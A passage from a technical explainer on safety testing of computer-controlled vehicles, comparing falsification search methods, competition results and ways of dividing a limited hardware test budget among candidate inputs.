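*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) ranks the execution paths through such software, the sequences of components that an input can activate, by how much inputs can increase the computation they require. For a safety test, engineers have to compare the increase with the deadline. If the deadline is 100 ms, a path that slows from 1 ms to 30 ms still meets it, but one that slows from 80 ms to 120 ms misses it despite a far smaller relative increase. Yuan and Kurdahi acknowledge that FaultGene does not yet take timing into account when it generates tests.

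### Links missing from the diagram

Any ranking based on a diagram can miss a failure that spreads through a link the diagram leaves out. *Safety Graph* (2026) gives an example from Tennessee Eastman, a standard simulated chemical plant used to test control systems. Engineers often model attacks in an attack graph, which shows the steps an intruder could take, and faults in a fault tree, which shows how broken parts combine to cause an accident. Neither model contained a route to the plant's critical failure. The researchers found one when they modelled attacks, faults and safety responses together, because a safety response to a physical fault can give an attacker a new way in.

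The invented car's plausibility check could cause a similar problem. Suppose the tester's diagram shows the camera only as a check on the range sensor, with no arrow from the camera to the braking decision. The network would predict that camera errors are harmless. But if the camera overestimates the distance by 4 m while the range sensor is accurate, the controller discards the accurate reading and relies on the camera. The car needs 31 m to stop but starts braking 30 m from the obstacle, so it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. A single test run that perturbs only the camera would reveal this.

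A diagram can also reveal failures that single-input tests miss. If a diagram of the car with two range sensors showed that the controller uses the shorter reading, the tester would know to perturb both readings at once. DriveFI's published campaign selected one fault at a time, so it would not have found a failure that needs two.

The weighted sums are another weakness. The invented controller either brakes or does not, depending on whether the reading has reached 34 m, but a weighted sum would predict partial braking on both sides of that threshold. DriveFI also predicts only one time step ahead before assuming an emergency stop, so it could miss a fault whose effects build up over several seconds.

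| | Sensitivity tests | Network of the DriveFI type |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed to produce a ranking | 26 for twelve inputs, at one moment in the drive | Perhaps 820 to 2,050 fault injections, plus fault-free drives |
| Preparation | A list of inputs and their limits | A data-flow diagram and access to variables inside the software |
| Adding another moment or fault | More runs | A calculation, if the training data covers similar cases |
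| Link missing from the diagram | Found if a test happens to use it | Missed |

At 20 minutes per run, even 820 training injections would take 273 hours, but the invented bench has only 100 hours available, so they would have to be run in a simulator. Jha and colleagues also prepared the software by identifying the important variables by hand, modifying the source code and recompiling it. A tester may not be able to do this with a control unit bought from a supplier, which would rule the method out.

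The 26-run sensitivity design is the better choice for the twelve inputs of the invented car, at one speed and with one stopped obstacle. A network becomes worth building when faults can occur at thousands of moments and a simulator can supply the training data. The tester could still run the 26 tests on the bench to check the diagram. If an input reduces the margin when the network predicts no effect, the diagram is probably missing an arrow. If the network predicts a loss that the bench does not show, the real system may contain a check or backup that the diagram leaves out.

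## Searching for failures among the highest-ranked inputs

The ranking identifies the inputs that reduce the safety margin most, but not the values of those inputs that cause a collision. Falsification is the search for an input whose safety margin is zero or less. One such input disproves the claim that the system always meets its requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes falsification as a minimisation problem, in which the tester keeps changing the input to lower the margin and stops at the first run with a margin below zero. The plan for the invented car also stops if the margin is exactly zero.

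The sensitivity design uses 26 of the invented campaign's 300 runs, leaving 274 for this search. Search methods differ mainly in how they use earlier results to choose the next run.

### Turning a signal into a few numbers

A search algorithm works on a list of numbers, so testers usually reduce each changing signal to its values at a few moments, as in the earlier transmission example. Between these control points, the signal either stays constant or follows a smooth curve.

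Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give an example with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test consists of ten numbers, the values of seven throttle control points and three brake control points, with each set spread evenly over 50 seconds. With no braking, and full throttle at the first three points only, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the margin is 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, it reaches 120.2, which violates the requirement. The fourth throttle point, at 25 seconds, comes after the requirement has expired, but it still affects the result because the throttle curve starts to bend towards it at 16.7 seconds.

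The spacing of the points limits what the search can find. With points 8.3 seconds apart, no choice of values could produce two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, like those on Qantas Flight 72. Points every 0.6 seconds could, but each input would then need 84 numbers. Two spikes need only six numbers if each is described by its start time, height and length.

The ranking also keeps the list short. Twelve inputs with five control points each make 60 numbers, while the top three inputs make 15.

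### Random and adaptive random search

In random search, the tester picks each number at random within its limits, runs the test, and repeats until a run fails or the budget ends. The method needs only a pass or fail result from each run. How many runs it takes depends on what fraction of the permitted combinations cause failure. In the braking example, a range offset of b metres and a delay of d seconds cause a collision when b + 20d is 3 or more. One-eighth of the permitted combinations meet this condition, so random search takes eight runs on average to find a collision.

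Adding ten harmless input variables would not change the fraction of permitted inputs that fail, so random search works well even with many variables. It works poorly when failures are rare. If 1% of the permitted inputs fail, 274 runs have a 94% chance of finding a failure, but the chance drops to 24% if only 0.1% fail.

Random search also allows more runs on a slow bench, because the tester doesn't need one result to choose the next run. The 6 minutes of analysis can happen while the bench is busy with another test, so each run occupies the bench for 14 minutes instead of 20. The remaining time is then enough for 391 runs instead of 274.

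Adaptive random search spreads the tests out more evenly. Iqbal, Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Combining Search-based and Adaptive Random Testing for Black-box System Testing*, use these steps:

1. Run one random test.
2. Draw several more random tests without running them.
3. Measure how far each of these is from the nearest test already run.
4. Run the one that is farthest away, then return to step 2.

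The distance between two tests is the sum of the differences between their numbers, with each difference divided by the size of that number's range. The method still needs no safety margin. It tends to pick tests at the edges and corners of the permitted range, which suits the braking example because the car fails only when both perturbations are near their limits. It is little better than random search when failures fall in a tiny region in the middle of the range. It also loses its advantage when each test has many numbers, because random tests are then all about equally far apart.

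### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search makes small changes to the best test so far. The simplest version, which Iqbal and colleagues also used, keeps only one test at a time:

1. Run a random test and record its score.
2. Copy the test and change each of its k numbers with probability 1/k, so that on average one number changes.
3. Run the copy. If its score is at least as good, keep it and discard the original.
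4. Return to step 2.

For the invented car, the score would be the safety margin. Iqbal and colleagues tested real-time software in a simulated environment and scored each test by how close the environment came to an error state. They used 13 artificial systems and one industrial system that controls marine seismic survey equipment. Each campaign had up to 1,000 tests. The table shows how often a campaign found the fault.

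| System | Random | Adaptive random | Evolutionary | Evolutionary, then adaptive random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 13 artificial systems | 64% | 63% | 73% | 88% |
| Artificial system 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Artificial system 11 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Industrial system | 97% | 100% | 74% | 100% |

Evolutionary search can therefore be much better or much worse than random search, depending on the system. Iqbal and colleagues attribute the bad results to plateaus, where small changes to a test don't change its score, so the score can't guide the search. The car with two range sensors has such a plateau, because an error in just one sensor leaves the margin at 3 m. Step 3 can get the search across slowly, because it keeps a new test that scores the same as the last one. An error in sensor A can then stay in place until a later change adds one in sensor B.

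The last column of the table shows a combination of the two methods, which switches to adaptive random search after 50 consecutive tests without an improvement. Switching after 50 to 100 tests gave similar results, but switching after 10 lowered the average success rate from 88% to 66%. The 88% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose 50 using the same 13 systems. The industrial system is a fairer check, and the combination succeeded in all 39 campaigns on it. Nobody has shown that 50 is also right for a small budget, where it would be 18% of the 274 runs instead of 5% of the researchers' 1,000 tests.

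### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation spends computing time to save runs. It has four steps:

1. Run a first set of tests spread over the permitted range.
2. Fit a surrogate that predicts the margin of any untried test and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar margins.
3. Score many untried tests on the surrogate and run the most promising one.
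4. Add the result, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

A common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a run would lower the best margin so far. If that margin is m, and the surrogate predicts a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then

EI = (m − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (m − μ)/σ

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z.

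Suppose that the lowest margin so far is 1.0 m and the tester has time for one of two candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 1.2 m | 1.6 m |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 m | 1.0 m |
| z | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Expected improvement | −0.2 × 0.159 + 0.2 × 0.242 = 0.017 m | −0.6 × 0.274 + 1.0 × 0.333 = 0.169 m |
| Chance of a margin of zero or less | About one in a billion | 5.5% |

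The tester should run B. Its predicted margin is larger than A's, but the surrogate's predictions are very uncertain in that part of the range, so the true margin could be much lower. Candidate A will almost certainly have a margin close to 1.2 m.

The candidate with the highest expected improvement isn't always the most likely to fail. A candidate with a mean margin of 0.9 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m has an expected improvement of 0.108 m and practically no chance of failing. One with a mean margin of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 1.0 m has a lower expected improvement, 0.083 m, but a 2.3% chance of failing. Early in a search, the first may be worth running because it can guide the search toward lower margins. On the last run of the budget, the tester should choose the second.

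Bayesian optimisation needs a numerical margin from every run and typically takes between a few dozen and several hundred runs, including the first set. It stalls when each input consists of many numbers, because the first set then covers too little of the range. It also stalls when the margin jumps, as the invented car's does when the camera check starts discarding range readings. A surrogate that assumes smooth changes would blur together the margins on either side of that jump.

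### Tree search and adaptive stress testing

Tree search treats a test as a sequence of choices. The first branches of the tree are the possible values at the first control point, each of those splits into the possible values at the second, and so on. In Monte Carlo tree search, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Follow the branches that look best, with a bonus for those with few runs so far.
2. Add one new branch.
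3. Choose the remaining values at random and run the test.
4. Use the resulting margin to update the score of every branch on the path.

The method needs a margin at the end of each run and a short list of options at each step. It stalls when early choices are poor predictors of the result. The tree also grows quickly. One input with five possible levels at each of five control points has 3,125 possible tests, and 274 runs would cover less than 9% of them.

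The tool ForeSee uses the tree differently to avoid the scale problem, in which one quantity hides changes in another. The tree's branches are the parts of the requirement, such as the collision rule and the needless-braking rule. The search selects a part, and a numerical optimiser then searches for a violation of that part alone.

Adaptive stress testing also chooses disturbances one step at a time, but it looks for the most likely failure. A run scores well if it ends in failure, but loses points for each improbable disturbance. If it ends without a failure, it also loses points for how far from failure it was at the end. The algorithm, often tree search or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), adjusts its choices to raise the total score.

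Suppose records of the braking car show that errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 m for the range and 0.05 s for the delay. Setting both perturbations to their limits, 2 m and 0.1 s, causes a collision with a margin of −1 m. An offset of 1.5 m with a delay of 0.075 s brings the margin to zero and is nearly six times as likely. A search for the lowest margin would favour the first combination, while adaptive stress testing would favour the second.

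The method needs a model of how likely each disturbance is, so it suits weather and component faults better than attacks. It usually takes thousands of simulated runs, and it stalls if the score does not reflect progress toward a failure.

### Eight tools and 1,500 runs

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify computer-controlled physical systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of its falsification category, in which eight tools took part. The benchmarks are all simulation models of systems, including an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, a line of five cars, a fighter jet's ground-collision avoidance system, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Each benchmark has one or more requirements written in temporal logic.

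The teams ran their own tools, with ten trials for each requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. They could choose how to describe the input signals in one version of the contest, while the other required every tool to use the same format of constant segments. The organisers then reran the submitted inputs where their checking software allowed it. The report gives how many of the ten trials succeeded, how many of those the check confirmed, and the mean and median number of simulations in the successful trials.

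The table below shows results for four requirements of the automatic transmission, using the fixed signal format. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the mean number of runs.

| Requirement | Random | Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | Tree search (ForeSee) | Bayesian (Ψ-TaLiRo) | Language model (GLLMPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
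| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10; 31 | 8; 473 | 5; 1,132 | 10; 1 |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10; 19 | 10; 83 | 10; 21 | 7; 52 | 10; 14 | 10; 1 |
| Fourth gear, once selected, stays in for 2.5 s | 10; 48 | 10; 119 | 10; 23 | 10; 40 | 10; 37 | 10; 161 |
| Speed stays below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays below 3,000 | 10; 472 | 9; 294 | 10; 53 | 10; 252 | 6; 782 | 9; 317 |

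Random search succeeded in every trial on three of these requirements, and on the second it was faster than three of the five tools. On the first, it found no failure in 15,000 runs, which suggests that fewer than about 0.02% of the permitted inputs cause one. The invented campaign would have almost no chance of finding such a failure at random.

ATheNA also failed on the first requirement, which is surprising because its engineers had added a score that rewarded high throttle and low braking. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. GLLMPro had no hand-written score, but its language model found a failure on the first run of every trial, presumably by proposing full throttle and no brake. A tester can copy this in one run by starting with every input at its worst limit. The 26-run design for the invented car already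 includes that run.

CRLFal did well on all four requirements with a limit of 100 simulations. Of these tools, it is the most similar to adaptive stress testing, but it searches for any failure rather than the most likely one. It calculates how much each moment of a run contributes to breaking the requirement, which gives the learning algorithm feedback long before the run ends. This early feedback may explain why it didn't need thousands of runs.

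The Bayesian results in the table understate how well the method can perform. Ψ-TaLiRo had a total of 1,500 runs for all ten transmission requirements and used the first 100 for its initial sample. Part-X, another method in the same toolbox, starts with 20 runs and divides the input range into regions, each with its own surrogate. It found a violation of the speed requirement in all ten trials, after 31 runs on average.

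The mean number of runs can mislead because it leaves out unsuccessful trials. ForeSee's eight successful trials on the speed requirement averaged 473 runs. If its two unsuccessful trials each used the full 1,500, ForeSee averaged 848 runs for every failure it found.

Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, since the tools covered different requirements and some needed careful tuning for each one. The list of entrants also affects how hard a benchmark looks. No tool broke the steam condenser's pressure requirement in 2026. In 2025, a tool called FReaK broke it in all ten trials with freely chosen signals, after 45 runs on average (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*), but FReaK didn't take part in 2026. Ten trials is also a small sample. ForeSee broke the speed requirement five times in 2025 and eight times in 2026, a difference that could easily be chance.

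### Language models as falsifiers

GLLMPro was new to the competition in 2026. In a separate study, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built another such tool, LLM-Falsifier, and compared it with the published 2025 results and with random sampling. LLM-Falsifier's prompt contains the requirement, the names and limits of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs, each with its margin, some output values and the moment that determined the margin. The language model proposes one new test, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

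To save money, the researchers limited each trial to 100 runs, while the competition tools had 1,500. They ranked the tools by successful trials out of ten, then by mean number of runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, it found a failure on the first run of every trial. A purely numerical method could do that only by luck, because it has no information before its first run.

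Most of the advantage seems to come from the signal names. With a prompt that listed only numbered inputs and their margins, a small model, GPT-5 nano, needed 25 runs on average to break the speed requirement and failed in one trial of ten. With the requirement and the signal names added, it succeeded in every trial and needed 1.4 runs on average. The names can also mislead the model. On one requirement for the line of cars, it succeeded in all ten trials with the bare prompt but in only five with the names and the requirement added.

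The main tool, which used the larger GPT-5 mini, found no failure for four requirements. Two of those concern gear changes, and because a gear is a whole number, the margin stays at the same few values and does little to guide the search. On a requirement for a neural network that positions a magnet, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one trial of ten, whereas random sampling succeeded in all ten, after an average of 39 runs. GLLMPro had similar trouble in the competition, where it took more than three times as many runs as random search to break the fourth-gear requirement.

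These results probably overstate slightly how well language models perform. The transmission benchmark has been public for about a decade, so a model may have seen inputs that make it fail during training. Its signals also have descriptive names such as "throttle" and "speed". The inputs of a supplier's control unit might instead be labeled with codes that the tester would have to explain in the prompt. However, both tools used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

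GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds to propose each test for the transmission. That delay would be a problem in fast simulation but not on the invented bench, where it is about 7% of a 20-minute hardware run. The researchers put the cost of their whole evaluation at around $100.

### From fast simulations to 274 noisy runs

None of the competition's benchmarks ran on hardware, and a method that does well in the competition could do badly on a hardware test bench. A bench allows fewer runs, and on the last requirement in the transmission table, only CRLFal and ForeSee averaged fewer than 274. A tester also gets one campaign instead of ten trials, so a method that succeeds in eight trials out of ten has a one-in-five chance of finding nothing.

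Noise is harder to deal with. A deterministic simulation gives the same margin each time it runs a test, but on the invented bench the margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Suppose an evolutionary search tries a change that truly lowers the margin by 0.2 m. If the tester runs the old and new tests once each, the new test will look worse 39% of the time. Running each test three times reduces this to 31% but triples the number of runs. The search can also get stuck on one unusually low reading, because later tests with truly lower margins will look worse.

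Bayesian optimisation handles noise better, since a Gaussian process can model the noise and use neighbouring runs as well as repeats to estimate a result. The tester should then replace m in the formula with the surrogate's estimate for the best test, because noise probably made the lowest reading too low. Random search doesn't use earlier results, so noise can't affect which tests it picks.

Noise also creates failures that don't repeat. If the true margin is 1 m, a single run has a 2.3% chance of measuring a margin of zero or less, and 100 runs near that point have a 90% chance of recording at least one failure. Those collisions are real but rare if message timing causes the variation, and false if measurement error causes it.

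Tree search can lose another advantage on hardware. Many simulators can save their state halfway through a run, which lets the search try several continuations from that point. A real control unit usually has to restart, so each continuation takes a full 20-minute run, and a later run may not reach the same halfway state as the first.

The industrial system that Iqbal and colleagues tested is the closest of these examples to a real test bench, because it ran real software against a real clock. Each test took one minute, so 1,000 tests took more than 16 hours. Random and adaptive random search beat evolutionary search on this system, but the fault was evidently easy to reach, so this result is weak evidence about rare failures.

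Bayesian optimisation best suits the invented car, which has a few important inputs and moderate noise. The tester can train the surrogate on the results of the 26 screening runs, add a few tests suggested by an engineer or a language model, and switch to adaptive random search if the margin stops falling. The ranges in the table are rough judgements based on the results above.

| Method | Budget | Length of the list of numbers | Noise | Access and information |
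|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Any, if failures are common | Any | Cannot misdirect the search | Pass or fail |
| Adaptive random search | Tens to hundreds of runs | Up to about 10 | Cannot misdirect the search | Pass or fail |
| Evolutionary search | Hundreds of runs or more | Tens | Often misleads comparisons between single runs | A margin for each run |
| Bayesian optimisation | About 50 to a few hundred runs | Up to about 15 | The surrogate can include it | A margin for each run |
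| Tree search | Hundreds to thousands of runs | Long sequences with few options at each step | Blurs the scores of branches with few runs | A margin for each run, and preferably a way to save and restore the system's state |
| Adaptive stress testing | Thousands of runs, so normally in simulation | Long sequences | Slows learning | Control of each step, and a model of how likely each disturbance is |
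| Language model | Fewer than 100 runs | Tens, if the names have a clear physical meaning | Unknown | A written requirement, meaningful signal names and recorded outputs |

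## Dividing the remaining runs

A 26-run screening leaves 274 of the invented campaign's 300 runs. A tester who spends all of them on searching has none left to check the ranking, or to repeat a failure and find out whether it was noise. A full plan sets runs aside for both:

| Purpose | Runs | Bench hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 65 | 21.7 |
| Search among the ranked candidates | 144 | 48 |
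| Random runs held in reserve | 60 | 20 |
| Confirming failures | 31 | 10.3 |
| Total | 300 | 100 |

The 65 screening runs are enough for five Morris trajectories, or for the 26-run design plus three trajectories in case the separate losses aren't additive. If the first 26 runs settle the ranking, the other 39 can go to the search.

The 144 search runs have to cover several candidates, each an input or group of inputs that gets its own search. The screening might suggest eight, most of which should be pairs or larger groups, because the speed error, the range error and the delay are each harmless alone.

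### Equal shares and shares by rank

Equal shares give each candidate 18 of the 144 runs and don't depend on the ranking being right. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares equal shares with testing each driving situation as often as it occurs on the road. If the dangerous situation makes up 2% of driving, testing by frequency would give it 3 runs instead of 18. If it makes up 40%, it would get 58 runs, and equal shares would be the worse choice.

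A tester who trusts the ranking can give each candidate a share of the runs proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank. The eight candidates then get 53, 26, 18, 13, 11, 9, 7 and 7 runs.

Liu and Tong (2026), in *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing*, tested such shares on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They recorded long test campaigns on 143 contracts with known flaws, then replayed the recordings to see how many flaws each way of dividing the budget would have found. With an average of 100 executions per contract, equal shares found the flaw in 53 contracts. The best possible division, chosen with hindsight, found it in 74. A perfect ranking closed only 29% of that gap, even with the best of three ways of turning ranks into shares, and a slightly imperfect ranking closed 10%.

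Knowing how many executions each contract needed was much more useful. Exact figures closed the whole gap and moderately noisy estimates closed 61% of it, though very noisy estimates did worse than equal shares. Likewise, in the braking campaign, if a search usually needs about 30 runs to find a failure, the candidate with 53 runs has too many and the candidates with 7 will probably use theirs up without finding one. A laboratory that tests successive versions of a controller should therefore record how many runs each search took.

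### Bandits

The tester can also adjust the shares as results come in. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play yields a reward and information about that machine. In testing, the candidates are the machines, and a natural reward is how much safety margin a run removes.

The simplest rule, ε-greedy, nearly always picks the candidate with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. The upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB1, picks the candidate with the highest value of

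Rⱼ + c√(2 ln n / Nⱼ)

where Rⱼ is candidate j's average reward, Nⱼ is the number of runs it has had, n is the total number of runs so far, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is a bonus for candidates with few runs. Suppose that after 40 runs, candidate A has removed 1.8 m on average over 30 runs and candidate B has removed 1.5 m over 10. With c = 1, the bonuses are 0.50 for A and 0.86 for B. The totals are 2.30 and 2.36, so B gets the next run despite its lower average.

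Zhang and colleagues used both rules to deal with the scale problem. Their method chooses which part of a two-part requirement to attack next, and the reward is the fraction of that part's starting margin that the search has removed. A drop from 3 m to 2 m scores 0.33 and a drop from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s² scores 0.5, so the scores can be compared even though the margins have different units.

The evidence that bandits save runs is mixed. Liu and Tong tried eight rules that used feedback during the campaign to divide the runs, and over the whole range of budgets all eight found fewer flaws than dividing the runs equally. UCB1 came close, finding flaws in 52.9 contracts against 53.2 for equal division at 100 executions per contract. It was rewarded for covering new code and exercised 14.4% more of the code, but new coverage was no better than chance at predicting which contracts were about to reveal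 a flaw.

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested a rule for dividing trials among scenarios by replaying 824 recorded trials of an AI agent that handles airline bookings. The rule estimates each scenario's chance of failure, adds some randomness to reflect the uncertainty, and multiplies by a severity score. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that the best possible choice would have found, compared with 25% when trials were divided equally. With 700 trials, the figures were almost 100% and 81%.

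That comparison favors bandits because it counts repeated failures of the same scenario, whereas a safety tester mostly wants new ones. Failures were also common, occurring in about a quarter or more of the trials under equal shares. The braking campaign has better feedback than Liu and Tong had, because a falling margin indicates that a collision is closer, but a mature controller will fail much less often than the booking agent.

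### A failure in one run out of 20

A more basic problem with rules that seek the best average is that they can favor a candidate that never causes a collision over one that sometimes does. In an invented example, one candidate always leaves a margin of 1 m. Another leaves 3 m in 95% of its runs and −5 m in the other 5%, which could happen if two redundant sensors were rarely wrong at the same time. The second candidate looks much safer because its average margin is 2.6 m, but it is the only one that causes collisions.

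With the margin lost as the reward and c = 1, UCB1 would give the second candidate two of the 144 runs, unless one of those two failed. The chance of finding the collision would be about 10%. Equal shares would give the candidate 72 runs and a 98% chance. Raising c would help, but the tester doesn't know in advance by how much.

*Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) shows the same effect in a simulation with three sources of random numbers. One source returned zero 80% of the time but occasionally produced the most extreme values. UCB settled on a different source, which had the highest average. In another simulation, a single source had both the highest average and the most extreme values, and UCB did well.

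### Aiming at the lowest margin

Carpentier and Valko's own rule estimates the most extreme result each source is likely to produce, and favours the source with the highest optimistic estimate. It assumes that extreme values have no upper limit, but braking margins do, because the invented car cannot hit the obstacle faster than 20 m/s, which corresponds to a margin of −25 m. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) proposes MaxUCB for bounded results, although the rule is designed for choosing machine-learning models.

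A simpler approach is to score each candidate by its lowest margin so far. This catches the rare collision, but it is sensitive to noise. Suppose that one candidate's true margin is 0.3 m lower than another's, and that single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The chance of putting the two in the wrong order is roughly as follows:

| Runs for each candidate | Comparing averages | Comparing lowest margins |
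|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15% | 25% |
| 18 | 4% | 20% |

More runs make the averages much more reliable but improve the estimates of the lowest margins very little. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) suggests dividing each candidate's runs into batches, taking the most extreme result in each batch, and comparing the medians. With three batches of six, the 20% in the table falls to about 16%. The paper's recommended settings, which use more and smaller batches, would take about 125 runs per candidate, or 1,000 for eight. The median also hides a collision that occurs in only one batch, so the tester has to follow up every failure regardless of its candidate's score.

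Candidates' lowest margins are comparable only if the candidates had the same number of runs, because noise alone would make the lowest of 42 readings nearly half a metre lower than the lowest of six.

### Successive halving

Successive halving keeps the numbers equal at every comparison. The tester gives all the candidates the same number of runs, discards the worse half, and divides the next part of the budget among the rest. With a budget of B runs and n candidates at the start, each of the s candidates still in the search gets

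B / (s × log₂ n)

runs in a round. For 144 runs and eight candidates, log₂ n is 3, so each round uses 48 runs.

| Round | Candidates | Runs for each | Total for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 42 |

The last two candidates get 42 runs each, more than twice an equal share. If a candidate produces a failure, the tester should try to reproduce it and, if it recurs, give the candidate's unused runs to the others. Stopping at the first failure without reproducing it is risky. Under one of Liu and Tong's rules, testing moved on after any report of a flaw. This found 46 flawed contracts, compared with 53 for equal shares, probably because many first reports were of the wrong kind of flaw.

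Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied halving to tuning machine-learning models. It typically matched the accuracy of the standard methods about ten times faster. They also proved how large a budget is enough to guarantee that the best candidate survives. By their formulas, the guarantee for eight candidates always takes a larger budget with halving than with equal shares, and halving needs the smaller budget only with more than 20 candidates. These are worst-case figures, but they mean that the case for halving in this campaign rests on a practical benefit, which is that it gives two searches enough runs to make progress.

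### Candidates dropped too early

The first cut may depend mostly on luck, because each search has had only six runs. Bayesian optimisation, for example, would still be working through its first set of tests. The tester can reduce this problem by starting each search from the relevant screening results. If the fourth and fifth candidates differ by less than about 0.5 m, it is also worth repeating the lowest run of each before dropping either.

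Another option is to start with fewer candidates. Four candidates would get 18 runs each in the first round, and the best two would get 36 more each. *Hyperband* (2016) avoids having to choose a single starting number by running several halvings that start with different numbers of candidates, but 144 runs are too few to divide that way.

*Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits* (2020) gives a more cautious rule for dropping a candidate. It assumes that each improvement is no larger than the one before. If a search has reached a margin of 2.4 m and its last run lowered the margin by 0.1 m, then 12 more runs can bring it to 1.2 m at best. The tester can drop that candidate if a rival has already reached 1 m. If the last run had lowered the margin by 0.3 m, the candidate would stay, because it could still reach −1.2 m.

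The two redundant sensors break that assumption, because the margin improves only once both are wrong. Until then the last improvement is zero, so the rule would discard the pair as soon as any rival's margin fell below 3 m. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, show that when candidates improve with practice, every method needs a sufficiently large budget. A tester with a small budget could reserve a place in the second round for a candidate that an engineer considers dangerous, regardless of its first six margins.

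### Sixty random runs

The reserve of 60 runs protects against a wrong ranking. The tester draws each run at random from the permitted values of all twelve inputs, including the low-ranked ones.

In the invented car, if the speed error, the delay and the range error each take any value up to their limits, those three alone cause a collision in about 62% of draws. Running those draws would be a waste because the tester would learn nothing new. The tester can avoid this by predicting each draw's margin from the screening results and redrawing any that falls below 1 m, which takes no bench time. A collision in the remaining draws then means that the ranking is wrong or, occasionally, that noise caused the collision.

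If a failure region fills a fraction p of the space the tester samples, n independent runs will hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Size of the failure region | 30 runs | 60 runs | 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 2% | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | Over 99% |

With sixty runs, a team will therefore find most large gaps in the ranking but miss many small ones. The table is correct only if every run inside the region fails. If only half do, a 2% region is as hard to find as a 1% region where every run fails.

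Suppose the team had set the limit for the range error at 2.5 m. The camera check discards an error that large, so the range error would have come last in the screening. A reserve run might then combine a range error of 1.9 m with a delay of 0.09 s. The screening results predict a margin of 1.2 m, but the actual margin is −0.7 m.

The tester should first repeat the run, then remove half of the perturbations at a time to find out which ones cause the failure. If only one of twelve perturbations were responsible, this would take about four runs. Here it would take more, because the collision needs both the range error and the delay. That pair should replace the weakest candidate in the search and get as many runs as the other candidates have had. The tester also needs to find out why the screening missed it. Any other input with a plausibility check could have the same problem, so the tester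 should try each one just below its check's threshold. If a second low-ranked input causes a failure, the ranking is probably a poor guide, and the tester should switch some of the remaining search runs to random ones.

All of this takes time, so it makes sense to do about 20 of the 60 reserve runs alongside each round of halving instead of leaving them all until the end.

### Several benches at once

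*The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) studies rules that choose runs in a few batches. The runs in a batch can go in parallel, but results can change the choices less often. Successive halving already works in three batches. Each candidate's own search is still sequential if it needs one result to choose the next run.

| Benches | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total time |
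|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h | 48 h |
| 2 | 8 h | 8 h | 8 h | 24 h |
| 4 | 4 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
| 8 | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 14 h |

Going from four benches to eight saves only two hours, because the last round has just two searches. With four benches, two are idle for 8 hours each during that round, which is enough time for 48 of the 60 reserve runs. But a surprising result from those runs would come too late for the search to follow up.

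When a bench breaks down, it also delays the end of the round for all the others. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) describes a version of halving that promotes a promising candidate without waiting for the round to finish. With only eight candidates, early promotion could easily pick the wrong one, so a short wait is usually better.

Two benches may also give slightly different margins for the same test. If one reads 0.3 m low, every candidate tested only on that bench will look more dangerous than it is. Rotating the candidates between benches prevents this, and running the unperturbed test on each bench at the start of the day would reveal the offset.

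## Using simulation to choose hardware tests

A run on the hypothetical bench takes 20 minutes. If a software simulation of the same car takes one second, the tester can simulate 1,200 cases in the time of one hardware run, so it makes sense to simulate thousands of cases and run only the most dangerous ones on the bench. How well this works depends on how often the simulation and the hardware agree, which varies widely. In one study, 95% of the simulated failures recurred on a real robot, but in another, failures in a simple simulator rarely recurred in a more detailed one.

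### Surrogates fitted to earlier runs

A surrogate is even faster than a simulator and can score a new case almost instantly. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for drones, in which a neural network scores many candidate flights and the tester simulates only a few.

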